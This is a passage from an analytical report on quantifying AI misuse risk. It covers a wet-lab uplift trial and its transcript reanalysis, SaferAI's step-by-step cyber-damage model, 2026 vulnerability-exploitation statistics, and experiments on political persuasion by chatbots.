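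Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the forecasters they surveyed had expected 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet group. After seeing the result, most of the forecasters lowered their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak or left them unchanged.

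Because so few participants succeeded, the main result is weak evidence about the size of the effect. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate, 7.8% against 6.6% for the internet group. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that nearly 19% of the internet group would succeed. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

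They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance. But it uses far more of the data, because many people completed one task but not all three.

| Quantity estimated | Risk ratio, AI to internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
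| Completing all three core tasks, from the model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Completing a "typical" task, from the model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The model gives a probability of about 86% that AI helps with a typical task. The interval for the size of the effect runs from a moderate hindrance to well over a doubling.

The figure of 1.42 is the one most likely to be used in a risk model, and it is easy to misuse. The same statistical model gives a ratio of only 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, but an analyst who assumed that an attacker needs three such tasks might calculate 1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42 ≈ 2.9. Multiplying would be correct if the tasks were independent and AI helped equally with each. In the trial, participants could not start one of the tasks until they had finished another, and the AI group did better on some tasks than on others.

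Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into smaller steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps. The estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. On one core task, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

### How both sides could claim the result

People who think tacit knowledge is the obstacle could point to the main endpoint, where novices who used the models for eight weeks were no more likely to finish, even though the models did better than most experts on written tests. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if people learn laboratory work by watching someone do it. Participants who used the models more heavily did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. The extra progress through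 the early steps also fits this view, since a chatbot could help people choose an approach and get started, but they could still get stuck once the work depended on manual skill.

Those who think information is the obstacle could draw a different conclusion from the same steps. Someone who gets further in eight weeks may finish in sixteen. The models dated from mid-2025, and many participants did not use them fully. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports that some commentators said the trial confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge, while others said the models had not been good enough.

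The results for individual tasks fit poorly with a simple version of the tacit-knowledge account. The researchers expected one core task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55% of participants without AI completed it, compared with 69% of those with AI. The AI group did worse on only one task, which 16% of them completed, compared with 18% of the group without AI. That task began with a problem that participants could solve entirely on a computer, so if models can supply information but not skill, they should have helped most with it. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they gave researchers a reason to read the transcripts.

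Like other uplift trials, this one provides almost no evidence about access to materials or motive, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and paid the participants. Hong and colleagues warn that participants did the tasks separately, some in simplified form, and that the results do not show that participants could have set up a laboratory or run a whole project.

### The transcripts

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published their reanalysis of the task on which AI users had done slightly worse. They compared the AI group's chat logs with the participants' laboratory notebooks.

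The task had a computational step, in which participants had to choose the right components and a suitable technique, followed by hands-on work. According to the original coding, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested components, and 56 of them made a correct request. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task. It looked as if the models had got nearly everyone who requested components through the part that needed information, and that most of them had then failed for lack of skill.

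Rodriguez and colleagues found that the coding had been too generous. It counted a request as correct if it included the right components, even if the participant had also asked for several wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 participants had used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four had the right components but the wrong technique. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the hands-on part, and 12 of them did, so the success rate at that part could be as high as 41%.

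Rodriguez and colleagues say the rate could be "as high as" 41% because nobody can know whether the people who went wrong on the computer would also have failed at the bench. Those who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able in general. If none of the other 31 could have done the hands-on work, the rate for all 60 would have been 12 out of 60, or 20%, almost the same as the 21% from the original coding. The reanalysis therefore shows that the data are compatible with both 21% and 41%.

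The difference has a large effect on a forecast. If a better model had led all 60 people to the right choice, and they had then succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group. If the other 31 would have failed anyway, the figure would have stayed at 16% even with the better model. The trial's observed result is consistent with both cases.

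Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the mid-2025 models were much worse at handling badly written questions. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. Their findings are evidence about the quality of the advice, since no group of novices has yet repeated the task with the newer models. Even among the 29 people who had everything right on paper, 17 did not finish the task.

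SecureBio had published its essay calling the tacit-knowledge barrier a myth nine days earlier, and Nelly Mak is an author of both. This overlap is unlikely to have biased the recoding much, because the recoding relies on what participants wrote down at the time. The interpretation is more open to question. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had argued that novices would be unable to spot errors in a model's advice, and dozens of participants went ahead with wrong components or a wrong technique, so the transcripts can also be read as supporting the tacit-knowledge account. If bad advice was the main problem, better models will remove most of it, but if novices lack practical skill, they will keep failing even when the advice is right.

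### Novices or trained people

Even a conclusive trial of novices would not show how much AI helps trained scientists, who worry some analysts most. Trained scientists can recognise a bad answer and ask a precise follow-up question, and they may need help with only one part of a project. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason AI has helped professional researchers in other studies but did little for their own participants. Brent and McKelvey, who reject the claim that tacit knowledge is a barrier for novices, also complain that the usual benchmarks do not measure how much AI could help skilled people. As the previous section described, Anthropic's 2026 system cards treat rare expert talent as the limiting factor for new kinds of weapon.

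The argument for studying novices is that there are many of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 untrained people for every trained biologist, that the wish to cause mass harm is equally common in both groups, and that a trained attacker succeeds one time in 100. Novices then account for most of the total risk if their chance of success is above one in 100,000.

Which group matters more therefore depends partly on the first dispute. If tacit knowledge stops nearly all novices, their numbers are irrelevant and trials should recruit people with training. If a chatbot can get even a tiny fraction of novices past that obstacle, their numbers start to matter most. Righetti, who co-authored the trial, says in the METR essay that novices' ability without AI had been a major point of disagreement, and that the trial finally provided a baseline. However, the 6.6% figure can't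 be used as a novice attacker's chance of success, because it applies to separate tasks in a laboratory that someone else had stocked.

The assumption that intent is equally common in both groups is also doubtful. Aum Shinrikyo was an organisation with its own specialists, so counting individuals with degrees would not have measured what it could do. Its case can support either side. Trained people do sometimes join such projects, but the cult's specialists failed at work outside their own experience, which may be the kind of gap a model could fill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, but argues that they would still have to test its suggestions in the laboratory.

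A trial with experts would address this more directly, and Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such trials now. Teams of experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define when the work is new than when it follows an established procedure. Research that could itself be misused also requires closer oversight. These problems were all smaller in the novice trial, but it still took four people more than a year of full-time work and cost $1.9 million. Developers released four new frontier models while it was running.

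## Cyber attacks: estimating harm step by step

Biological attacks are rare, but criminals break into computers every day, and police forces, government agencies and security companies keep records of these break-ins. Analysts can therefore try to estimate every step from an AI system's abilities to the harm it adds. SaferAI published one of the first systematic attempts in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates the yearly damage in dollars from each of nine kinds of attack, with and without AI.

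### Nine scenarios and four factors

The team defined each scenario by its attacker, target and type of attack. They placed the attackers on an existing five-level scale, which runs from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

| Level | Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur with up to $1,000 | Invoice fraud by email |
| 2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft and extortion; sale of stolen login details |
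| 3 | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Knocking online services offline; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
| 4 | Leading cyber institution, standard operation | Disruption of a small infrastructure facility; disruption of a large one |
| 5 | Leading cyber institution, top-priority operation | Espionage |

The team favoured attacks that were already common, dropped unrealistic combinations, and kept only scenarios where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Because of that last criterion, the nine scenarios are a poor sample for judging how often AI helps attackers in general.

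For each scenario they used SaferAI's general formula, with the number of attempts split in two:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

Most of the detail is in the third term. SaferAI divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 objectives. An attacker has to complete every step in the model. The probability of success is therefore the product of the probabilities of the steps, each estimated on the assumption that the attacker has completed the one before:

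P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given step n − 1)

Small gains at each step multiply. If an attack has five steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 17% of the time. If AI raised the chance at every step to 80%, the attack would succeed about 33% of the time, nearly twice as often.

For the baseline, the team took numbers from government agencies, police, security companies and press reports, mostly from the few years before criminals used AI widely. A specialist reviewed each model. The records are patchy, and data on how often a particular step succeeds are rare, because attackers say little about their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

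### From a test score to a distribution of damage

To add AI to the model, the team had to connect each factor to something measurable. They looked at about two dozen benchmarks and chose two. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from security competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws.

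The team picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. They asked experts to suppose that attackers had an AI system able to solve every task up to a given one. The experts estimated how likely the attackers would be to complete this step and how many attackers there would be. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

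Collecting these answers is slow. The scenario of ransomware against small firms alone required 50 from each expert in each of two rounds, with a discussion in between. SaferAI approached 43 cyber security specialists, and the nine who agreed to take part estimated only this scenario. The estimates for the other eight scenarios, and so most of the published results on how much language models help attackers, came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It played five invented experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

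SaferAI combined the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables and each variable's probability distribution depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it. In this network, arrows run from the benchmark score to each factor, and from the factors to annual damage. Entering a higher score therefore changes the distribution of each factor, which changes the distribution of damage.

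The last stage is Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, and the products form a distribution of expected annual damage. Because each repetition uses only one expert's ranges, the computer never combines one expert's success rates with another's estimate of the number of attackers.

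The width of the final distribution represents parameter uncertainty, meaning the experts' doubts about the numbers. Every draw uses the same diagram of the scenario, so doubts about the diagram would not make the distribution wider.

### How AI adds to the total

SaferAI distinguishes several ways in which AI could increase damage. Volume uplift is the growth in the number of attacks:

volume uplift = (attempts per attacker × attackers, with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker × attackers, at baseline)

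Efficacy uplift is the probability of success with AI divided by the probability at baseline. As an invented example, suppose AI increases the number of attackers by 50%, the attempts per attacker by 20%, and the damage per success by 25%, and doubles the probability of success. Volume uplift is 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 and efficacy uplift is 2, so expected damage rises by a factor of 1.8 × 2 × 1.25 = 4.5.

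The team also calculated how much of the increase each factor accounts for. Because the factors multiply, they compared the logarithms of the gains. In the example, the probability of success accounts for 46% of the increase, the number of attackers for 27%, damage for 15% and attempts for 12%.

### Results

The best AI systems of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, raised the estimated damage above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. A hypothetical system that solved every task in both benchmarks would, by these estimates, raise the damage further. The estimates showed no consistent pattern of AI helping unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse, and little sign that ransomware gangs would move from small firms to large ones.

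The number of attempts per attacker was never the main source of the change. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would attract the police and require infrastructure that the attackers lack.

The biggest increase from AI at the time was in invoice fraud by email, and the simulated experts attributed it to better personalised messages. Neither benchmark tests that skill, as SaferAI acknowledges, so this result depends more on the estimators' general beliefs about AI than on the scores they were given.

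In the two remaining scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, estimated damage fell. The simulated experts thought that AI tools could slow skilled attackers down or mislead them, which is possible. But SaferAI found that the fall was partly a side effect of how the simulated experts expressed their doubts. For quantities such as damage, the team fitted a distribution whose mean is

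(lower limit + 4 × best guess + upper limit) ÷ 6

If a baseline estimate has limits of 5 and 105 and a best guess of 10, the mean is 25. Suppose a simulated expert raises the best guess to 12 but gives limits of 5 and 25. The mean drops to 13, although the expert believes that AI makes things worse. The simulated experts often gave much narrower ranges than the baseline, which also lowered individual factors in some of the other scenarios. The figure of seven out of nine is therefore an unreliable count of where the estimators thought AI would help.

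The human experts disagreed far more about quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. They may have disagreed less about probabilities partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

The human and simulated experts also agreed more closely on probabilities than on quantities in the one scenario that both estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Two quantities that were each 70% lower would shrink the total to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of its size, and in places the two groups' estimates of the increase in total damage did differ more than tenfold.

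Uplift trials can help to measure only one of the four factors, the probability of success, and the estimators already roughly agreed on it.

### What the diagrams leave out

The team lists many limits of its approach, and several concern the structure of the model.

Within each expert's answers, the model treats the factors as independent once the benchmark score is fixed. But lucrative attacks attract imitators, so the number of attacks and the damage from each can rise together. Suppose a new type of attack is equally likely to be lucrative or not. If it is, 300 attacks succeed each year, each causing $200,000 in damage. If not, 100 succeed, each causing $100,000. The expected annual damage is the average of $60 million and $10 million, or $35 million. An analyst who averages each factor separately and then multiplies gets 200 × $150,000 = $30 million.

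Each step in the model can only succeed or fail, so the model cannot represent an attacker who steals half the data, or one who gets in but leaves traces that make the next step harder.

In the model, an attack also follows a single route. Some steps include alternative methods, but failure at any step ends the attempt, whereas a real attacker might go back and try another way. SaferAI considered diagramming one typical network with many routes through it, but judged that data at that level were too sparse, that there might be too many estimates to manage, and that one network could not represent the variety of real ones.

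Criminals also divide up the work. Some break into networks only to sell the access. SaferAI modelled these sellers in detail but their customers only roughly. As in structure B of the counterfeiting example, an AI system that teaches a skill adds less risk if attackers can already buy the result.

The team left defenders' response to AI out of the model because they thought attackers were likely to adopt the technology faster. That may be true for a small water company but not for a large bank.

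Finally, the method cannot handle a new kind of attack. If nobody attempts that kind of attack today, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and calculating volume uplift would require dividing by zero. SaferAI says such threats need a different approach, so completeness uncertainty remains.

These omissions bias the estimate in different directions. Allowing only one route and ignoring that attackers are drawn to profitable attacks both make the total too low, but leaving out the defenders' response probably makes it too high. The estimate therefore can't safely be used as an upper or lower limit.

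### One broad question or many narrow ones

A simpler method would be to describe an AI system to the experts and ask how much damage it will cause in a year.

The argument for doing so is that experts who agree on every input but disagree on the total must disagree about how the inputs fit together. In SaferAI's procedure, the organisers draw the diagram, so they don't ask experts about this. Agreement on the narrow questions could then be mistaken for consensus while the main dispute goes unrecorded. Experts who answer the broad question can also account for anything else they think matters, such as criminals rushing into a profitable line of attack, companies spending more on security after heavy losses, and governments intervening.

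Defenders of narrow questions reply that a broad question lets each expert imagine a different scenario. If one answers $10 million and another $100 million, they may disagree about AI, or they may be picturing different attackers, victims and defences. With a fixed diagram, everyone answers the same question. SaferAI similarly says it publishes its numbers so that experts can "pinpoint exactly where they disagree".

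SaferAI's results support that claim for disputes about numbers. The team could trace the tenfold gap between human and simulated experts to the quantities, which would have been impossible with only the two totals. The diagram can also represent some of the effects that critics say it misses. Experts estimated the number of attackers separately for each level of AI ability, so an expert who thought easier success would attract newcomers could give a higher number. That effect is the difference between structures A and C in the counterfeiting example.

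The questions don't cover some other beliefs. An expert might think that the first wave of attacks will provoke a crackdown, or that the number of attackers depends on how much victims pay. The expert then has to adjust the answer to some other question or leave the objection out. One of the nine experts gave the same estimate for a factor however capable the AI system was, which the team records as a break from the usual pattern. The expert may have been careless, or may have thought that AI capability didn't affect that factor. If the latter, the expert was objecting to one of the arrows in the model, but the objection was recorded only as a number.

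Direct estimates can also hide disagreement. Suppose two experts both predict $50 million of damage, but one expects 1,000 attacks costing $50,000 each and the other expects ten attacks costing $5 million each. An analyst who collected only the totals would report that the experts agree, even though they have different theories of the threat and would recommend different defences.

The argument against narrow questions is right that agreement on the individual estimates doesn't validate the diagram's structure, but neither does agreement on the overall estimate. The argument for narrow questions is strongest where the dispute is about a factor already in the diagram. SaferAI's study can't show which method predicts damage better, because the experts gave only narrow estimates and the team did not compare the results with later losses.

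### Company thresholds and attack chains

AI companies' policies define a level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards, but mostly don't estimate damage. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2026) reviewed these thresholds and found that most are yes-or-no cut-offs with no probabilities. Many use words such as "meaningful" or "significant" without defining them. Many also compare a new model with earlier AI systems instead of with no AI, so risk can build up through small increases that each seem acceptable (the "boiling frog" problem).

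The few numbers in these policies measure different things. The company Magic refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI proposed a doubling of attackers' productivity in an early draft but dropped it in a later version. xAI defines a catastrophic event as one causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Only xAI's figures measure harm, and a company would need something like SaferAI's chain of estimates to connect them to a model's test scores.

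Jackson and colleagues also complain that companies concentrate on spectacular new abilities, such as breaking into a fully protected network without human help, even though a modest improvement in ordinary attacks could do more damage sooner. This dispute is about structure because it concerns which pathway an assessment should cover.

As a remedy, they propose Bayesian networks, which they value because anyone can inspect the arrows and because new evidence about one variable updates the probabilities of the others. Monte Carlo simulation, which they list as an alternative, can be used together with Bayesian networks. SaferAI used Monte Carlo sampling to do the calculations in its networks.

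Updating a network in this way changes the probabilities but not the arrows. If the diagram has no arrow from past losses to spending on defence, adding data on more incidents will not create one. Jackson and colleagues recognise that both the structure and the numbers need regular review, and suggest ways to test the structure. Analysts can check whether the arrows match established accounts of how attacks unfold, whether important variables are missing, and whether the model would have predicted recent incidents from earlier data. The last test is the most demanding, and the only one of the three that could expose a badly drawn diagram every expert had approved.

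Researchers at Google DeepMind took a narrower approach in 2025. They studied real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, using incidents recorded by Google's threat intelligence staff and its security firm Mandiant, and sorted attacks into seven types. They then looked for the most expensive steps in each attack, reasoning that AI changes the threat most where it makes an expensive step cheap. The framework helps decide which AI abilities to test, but does not estimate annual damage. It also makes its own structural assumption, that cost is what holds attackers back.

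SaferAI started from the DeepMind list when writing its own scenarios, but found that some of the listed types described only part of an attack. Phishing, for example, is one step, and the harm depends on what the attacker does next. SaferAI covered more of the path to harm than DeepMind did, but its data was worse because it relied mainly on public sources, and it had to fill the gaps with judgement.

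### Which pathway the 2026 records favour

Events since then allow a partial check. Researchers and companies record newly found software flaws in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year by 13 November 2026. A second count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Changes in how organisations report flaws also contributed, according to *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026). That article also covers a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 entries for 2026, which both November counts far exceeded.

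Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, analysed VulnCheck's records for the first half of 2026 and found that the number of flaws attackers exploit had not kept pace with the catalogue of known flaws. If a shortage of known flaws had been limiting attackers, the two should have risen at about the same rate.

| Measure | Earlier figure | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws added to the catalogue | Previous six months | 45% more |
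| Flaws newly known to be exploited | Previous six months | 495, or 10% more |
| Newly exploited flaws as a share of new entries | 2.7% in late 2023 | 1.4% |
| Exploited on or before the day of publication | 28.9% of exploited flaws in 2025 | 23.4% |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days |

About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, in line with VulnCheck's figures for 2024 and 2025. Garrity also traced 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. By this measure, flaws found with AI's help are no more dangerous than the rest. But the list includes only reported flaws, so it omits any that attackers found with AI and kept to themselves.

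Cornelißen reports that the exploited share was still stable at about 1.4% in November. A stable share of a catalogue that has doubled in size would mean much more exploitation, since 1.4% of 100,222 is about 1,400 flaws, and VulnCheck (2026) added only 884 to its list of exploited flaws in all of 2025. The evidence against the simple pathway is the fall in the share in the first half of the year, from 1.9% a year earlier according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). If the share has stopped falling while the catalogue keeps growing, the number of exploited flaws must now be growing just as fast as the catalogue.

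Google's researchers found a steeper rise. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Google's totals are much smaller than VulnCheck's, so the two organisations are clearly counting different things, and only the trends are worth comparing.

The two sets of figures agree more closely on the mechanism. Google attributes the increase to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that were already public, not to "a flood of new zero-days" (flaws that attackers use before the software's maker knows about them). VulnCheck's percentages imply that about 256 flaws were exploited on or before publication in 2025, an average of 128 per half-year, compared with 116 in the first half of 2026. Neither organisation found that AI had given attackers a surge of secret flaws.

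The evidence that attackers have become faster is weaker. VulnCheck's median time fell by a third, but the number of flaws exploited within a month hardly changed. The catalogue also contains many more recent flaws than it used to, so exploited flaws will tend to be newer even if attackers are no faster.

Overall, the records are evidence against a pathway in which AI finds more flaws and attacks rise in proportion. Before the surge, attackers used only a small fraction of the known flaws, so extra ones may add little. Defenders may also be fixing the new flaws before anyone can use them. Finally, Garrity warns that exploitation often comes months or years after publication, so some of the attacks on 2026's flaws may still be to come. The half-year figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

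They also provide little information about SaferAI's four factors. An exploited flaw counts once whether criminals use it against one company or ten thousand, and the records do not include losses. Invoice fraud, the scenario with the largest estimated uplift, may not require a software flaw.

The figures do show why leaving out defenders is such a large simplification. Garrity thinks giving defenders advanced models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. That depends on someone having time to fix the flaws. *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, describes a reporting system under strain. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports after low-quality and AI-assisted submissions overwhelmed them, and the company HackerOne paused new submissions to a programme that rewards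 people for finding flaws in shared internet software. An analyst who adds defenders to the model therefore has to decide whether a jump in discovered flaws makes software safer or, until those flaws are fixed, more exposed.

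## Persuasion: changed minds, changed votes or a worse information supply

Nobody records changed minds the way security companies record break-ins. Ballots are secret, and voters may not know what influenced them, so analysts who want to estimate the harm from AI persuasion rely heavily on experiments. They also disagree about what the harm would be. Candidates include changed minds, changed votes and a worse information supply.

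In the conversation pathway, talking to a chatbot changes people's political views. In the cheap-message pathway, AI makes political messages cheaper to write and tailor to different audiences, so people see more of them, even if each is no more convincing than before. In the information-supply pathway, AI fills the public's sources with errors or makes people distrust accurate ones.

| Pathway | Suitable endpoint |
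|---|---|
| Conversation | What people do, such as how they vote, some time after talking to a chatbot |
| Cheap messages | How many people see the messages, and what it costs to reach them |
| Information supply | How accurate people's beliefs are, and which sources they trust, across a whole society |

Most of the large experiments measure what people think a few minutes after a conversation, which is an early step on the conversation pathway. They provide much less evidence about the cost of reaching an audience. They are also poorly suited to detecting damage to the information supply, because the control group reads the same news and social media as everyone else.

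### Opinions after a conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest set of experiments, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. The researchers had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them to take one side on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation.

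The average shift was 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most effective combination of model, training, instructions and personalisation would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with checkable claims. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points on average.

These figures are points on a scale, not percentages of people. A ten-point average shift could mean that one person in ten swung from complete opposition to complete support, or that everyone moved from 20 to 30 and nobody changed sides.

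Opinions about well-known politicians moved less. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* by Vargiu and Nai (2025), preferences among more than 2,300 participants shifted by around 2 to 3 points out of 100. In a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits, perhaps because fewer people had firm views on it.

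*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled humans in text conversations with 6,923 people, a comparison neither of the previous two studies made. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a non-political conversation, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

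The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they said. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a system to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against AI.

The estimated uplift depends heavily on the baseline. AI added 4.6 points compared with a champion debater and about 13 compared with no persuasion. Campaigns can't send a skilled debater to every voter, so for most voters the alternative to a chatbot is no conversation, and the larger figure is more relevant.

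### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that measuring attitudes and multiplying by a conversion rate would give wrong estimates of behaviour. The researchers collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the UK. AI systems tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

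Conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These figures are percentages of people, unlike the attitude scores. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who did.

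The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. These figures are imprecise because there were so few conditions. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.47 to 0.55 for the first, so a moderate correlation is still possible. The finding about who signed is better evidence that the mechanisms differ. A model in which AI leads people to act only by changing their minds would miss those who already agreed and only needed prompting.

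The study of expert persuaders also tested behaviour. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI raised it by about 21 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

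Participants signed a petition or gave away part of a small bonus immediately after the conversation. Voting takes more effort and happens on a fixed date. Lin and colleagues came closest to measuring votes by asking people how they would vote if the election were held that day. In the US, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than people who had talked to the pro-Trump one. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the differences were between 6 and 10 points.

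A changed opinion affects an election only if the person votes. In the US experiment, supporters of either candidate rated themselves 2 to 3 points more likely to vote after talking to a chatbot that supported their candidate. The median participant had already said they were 100% certain to vote, so most of the gain came from people who were less sure. In Canada, the chatbots had no significant overall effect on supporters' likelihood of voting.

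None of these experiments recorded whether participants voted, or for whom. One obstacle is the number of participants needed. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two groups of evenly divided voters, a trial would need about 39,000 people in each group. For a tenth of a point, it would need 3.9 million in each. Repeated exposure is even harder to study. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week, but concluded that detecting the cumulative effect of several would take an unrealistic number of participants.

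### Attention, opposition and time

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were being paid, but a campaign has to find people who will talk to its chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to find such people with advertisements on Meta's platforms. One offered $1 for a conversation, and of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

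The people who do respond may also be harder to persuade. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that paid survey participants seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. Telling people that they are talking to AI does not seem to make them harder to persuade. In one of the team's experiments, a chatbot that said it was human was no more persuasive than one that said it was AI.

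If rival campaigns have equally good systems, their effects on the election result could largely cancel out, even though each campaign is persuading people. Each participant in the US experiment talked to a chatbot that favoured one candidate, and chatbots for both candidates had some effect. A voter who heard from both might end up close to where they started, but the experiment did not test this.

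Finally, the effects faded in all the available follow-ups. These studies used different issues and scales, so their results do not form a single curve.

| Study | Time since conversation | Share of the initial effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | Five weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, UK issues (2025) | One month | 36 to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, US candidates | About a month | 26%, not distinguishable from zero |
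| Hackenburg and colleagues, UK issues (2026) | Median of ten months | 14% |

Vargiu and Nai report that roughly a third of the effect on US candidate preference lasted a month. Lin and colleagues reached that estimate by checking whether the people who had moved furthest after the conversation were still furthest from their starting point later. When they compared the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups directly, about 26% of the difference in candidate preference remained. That difference could have been due to chance, and the follow-up was too small to show whether the effect had lasted. Intention to vote for Harris was still significantly higher in the pro-Harris group, but there was no such effect for Trump.

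At the ten-month follow-up, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. A conversation in January would therefore matter much less to a November election than the immediate result suggests. A campaign could try to hold its conversations in the final week, but it would then need everyone's attention while its opponents were competing for it.

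### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues combined persuasion and exposure in one figure, the cost of persuading one voter:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who are persuaded

The researchers started with an experiment on support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that US states charge their residents. A conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points at the follow-up. They used the 5-point figure for both.

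Chen and colleagues assumed that a campaign would show the video as an unskippable advertisement, which campaign professionals priced at about $50 per thousand views, or $0.05 per view. People pay less attention to an advertisement than to a video in a paid survey, so the team asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The team used the lowest because campaign effects are often minimal and experts tend to overestimate them. This reduced the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, for a cost of $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per viewer persuaded.

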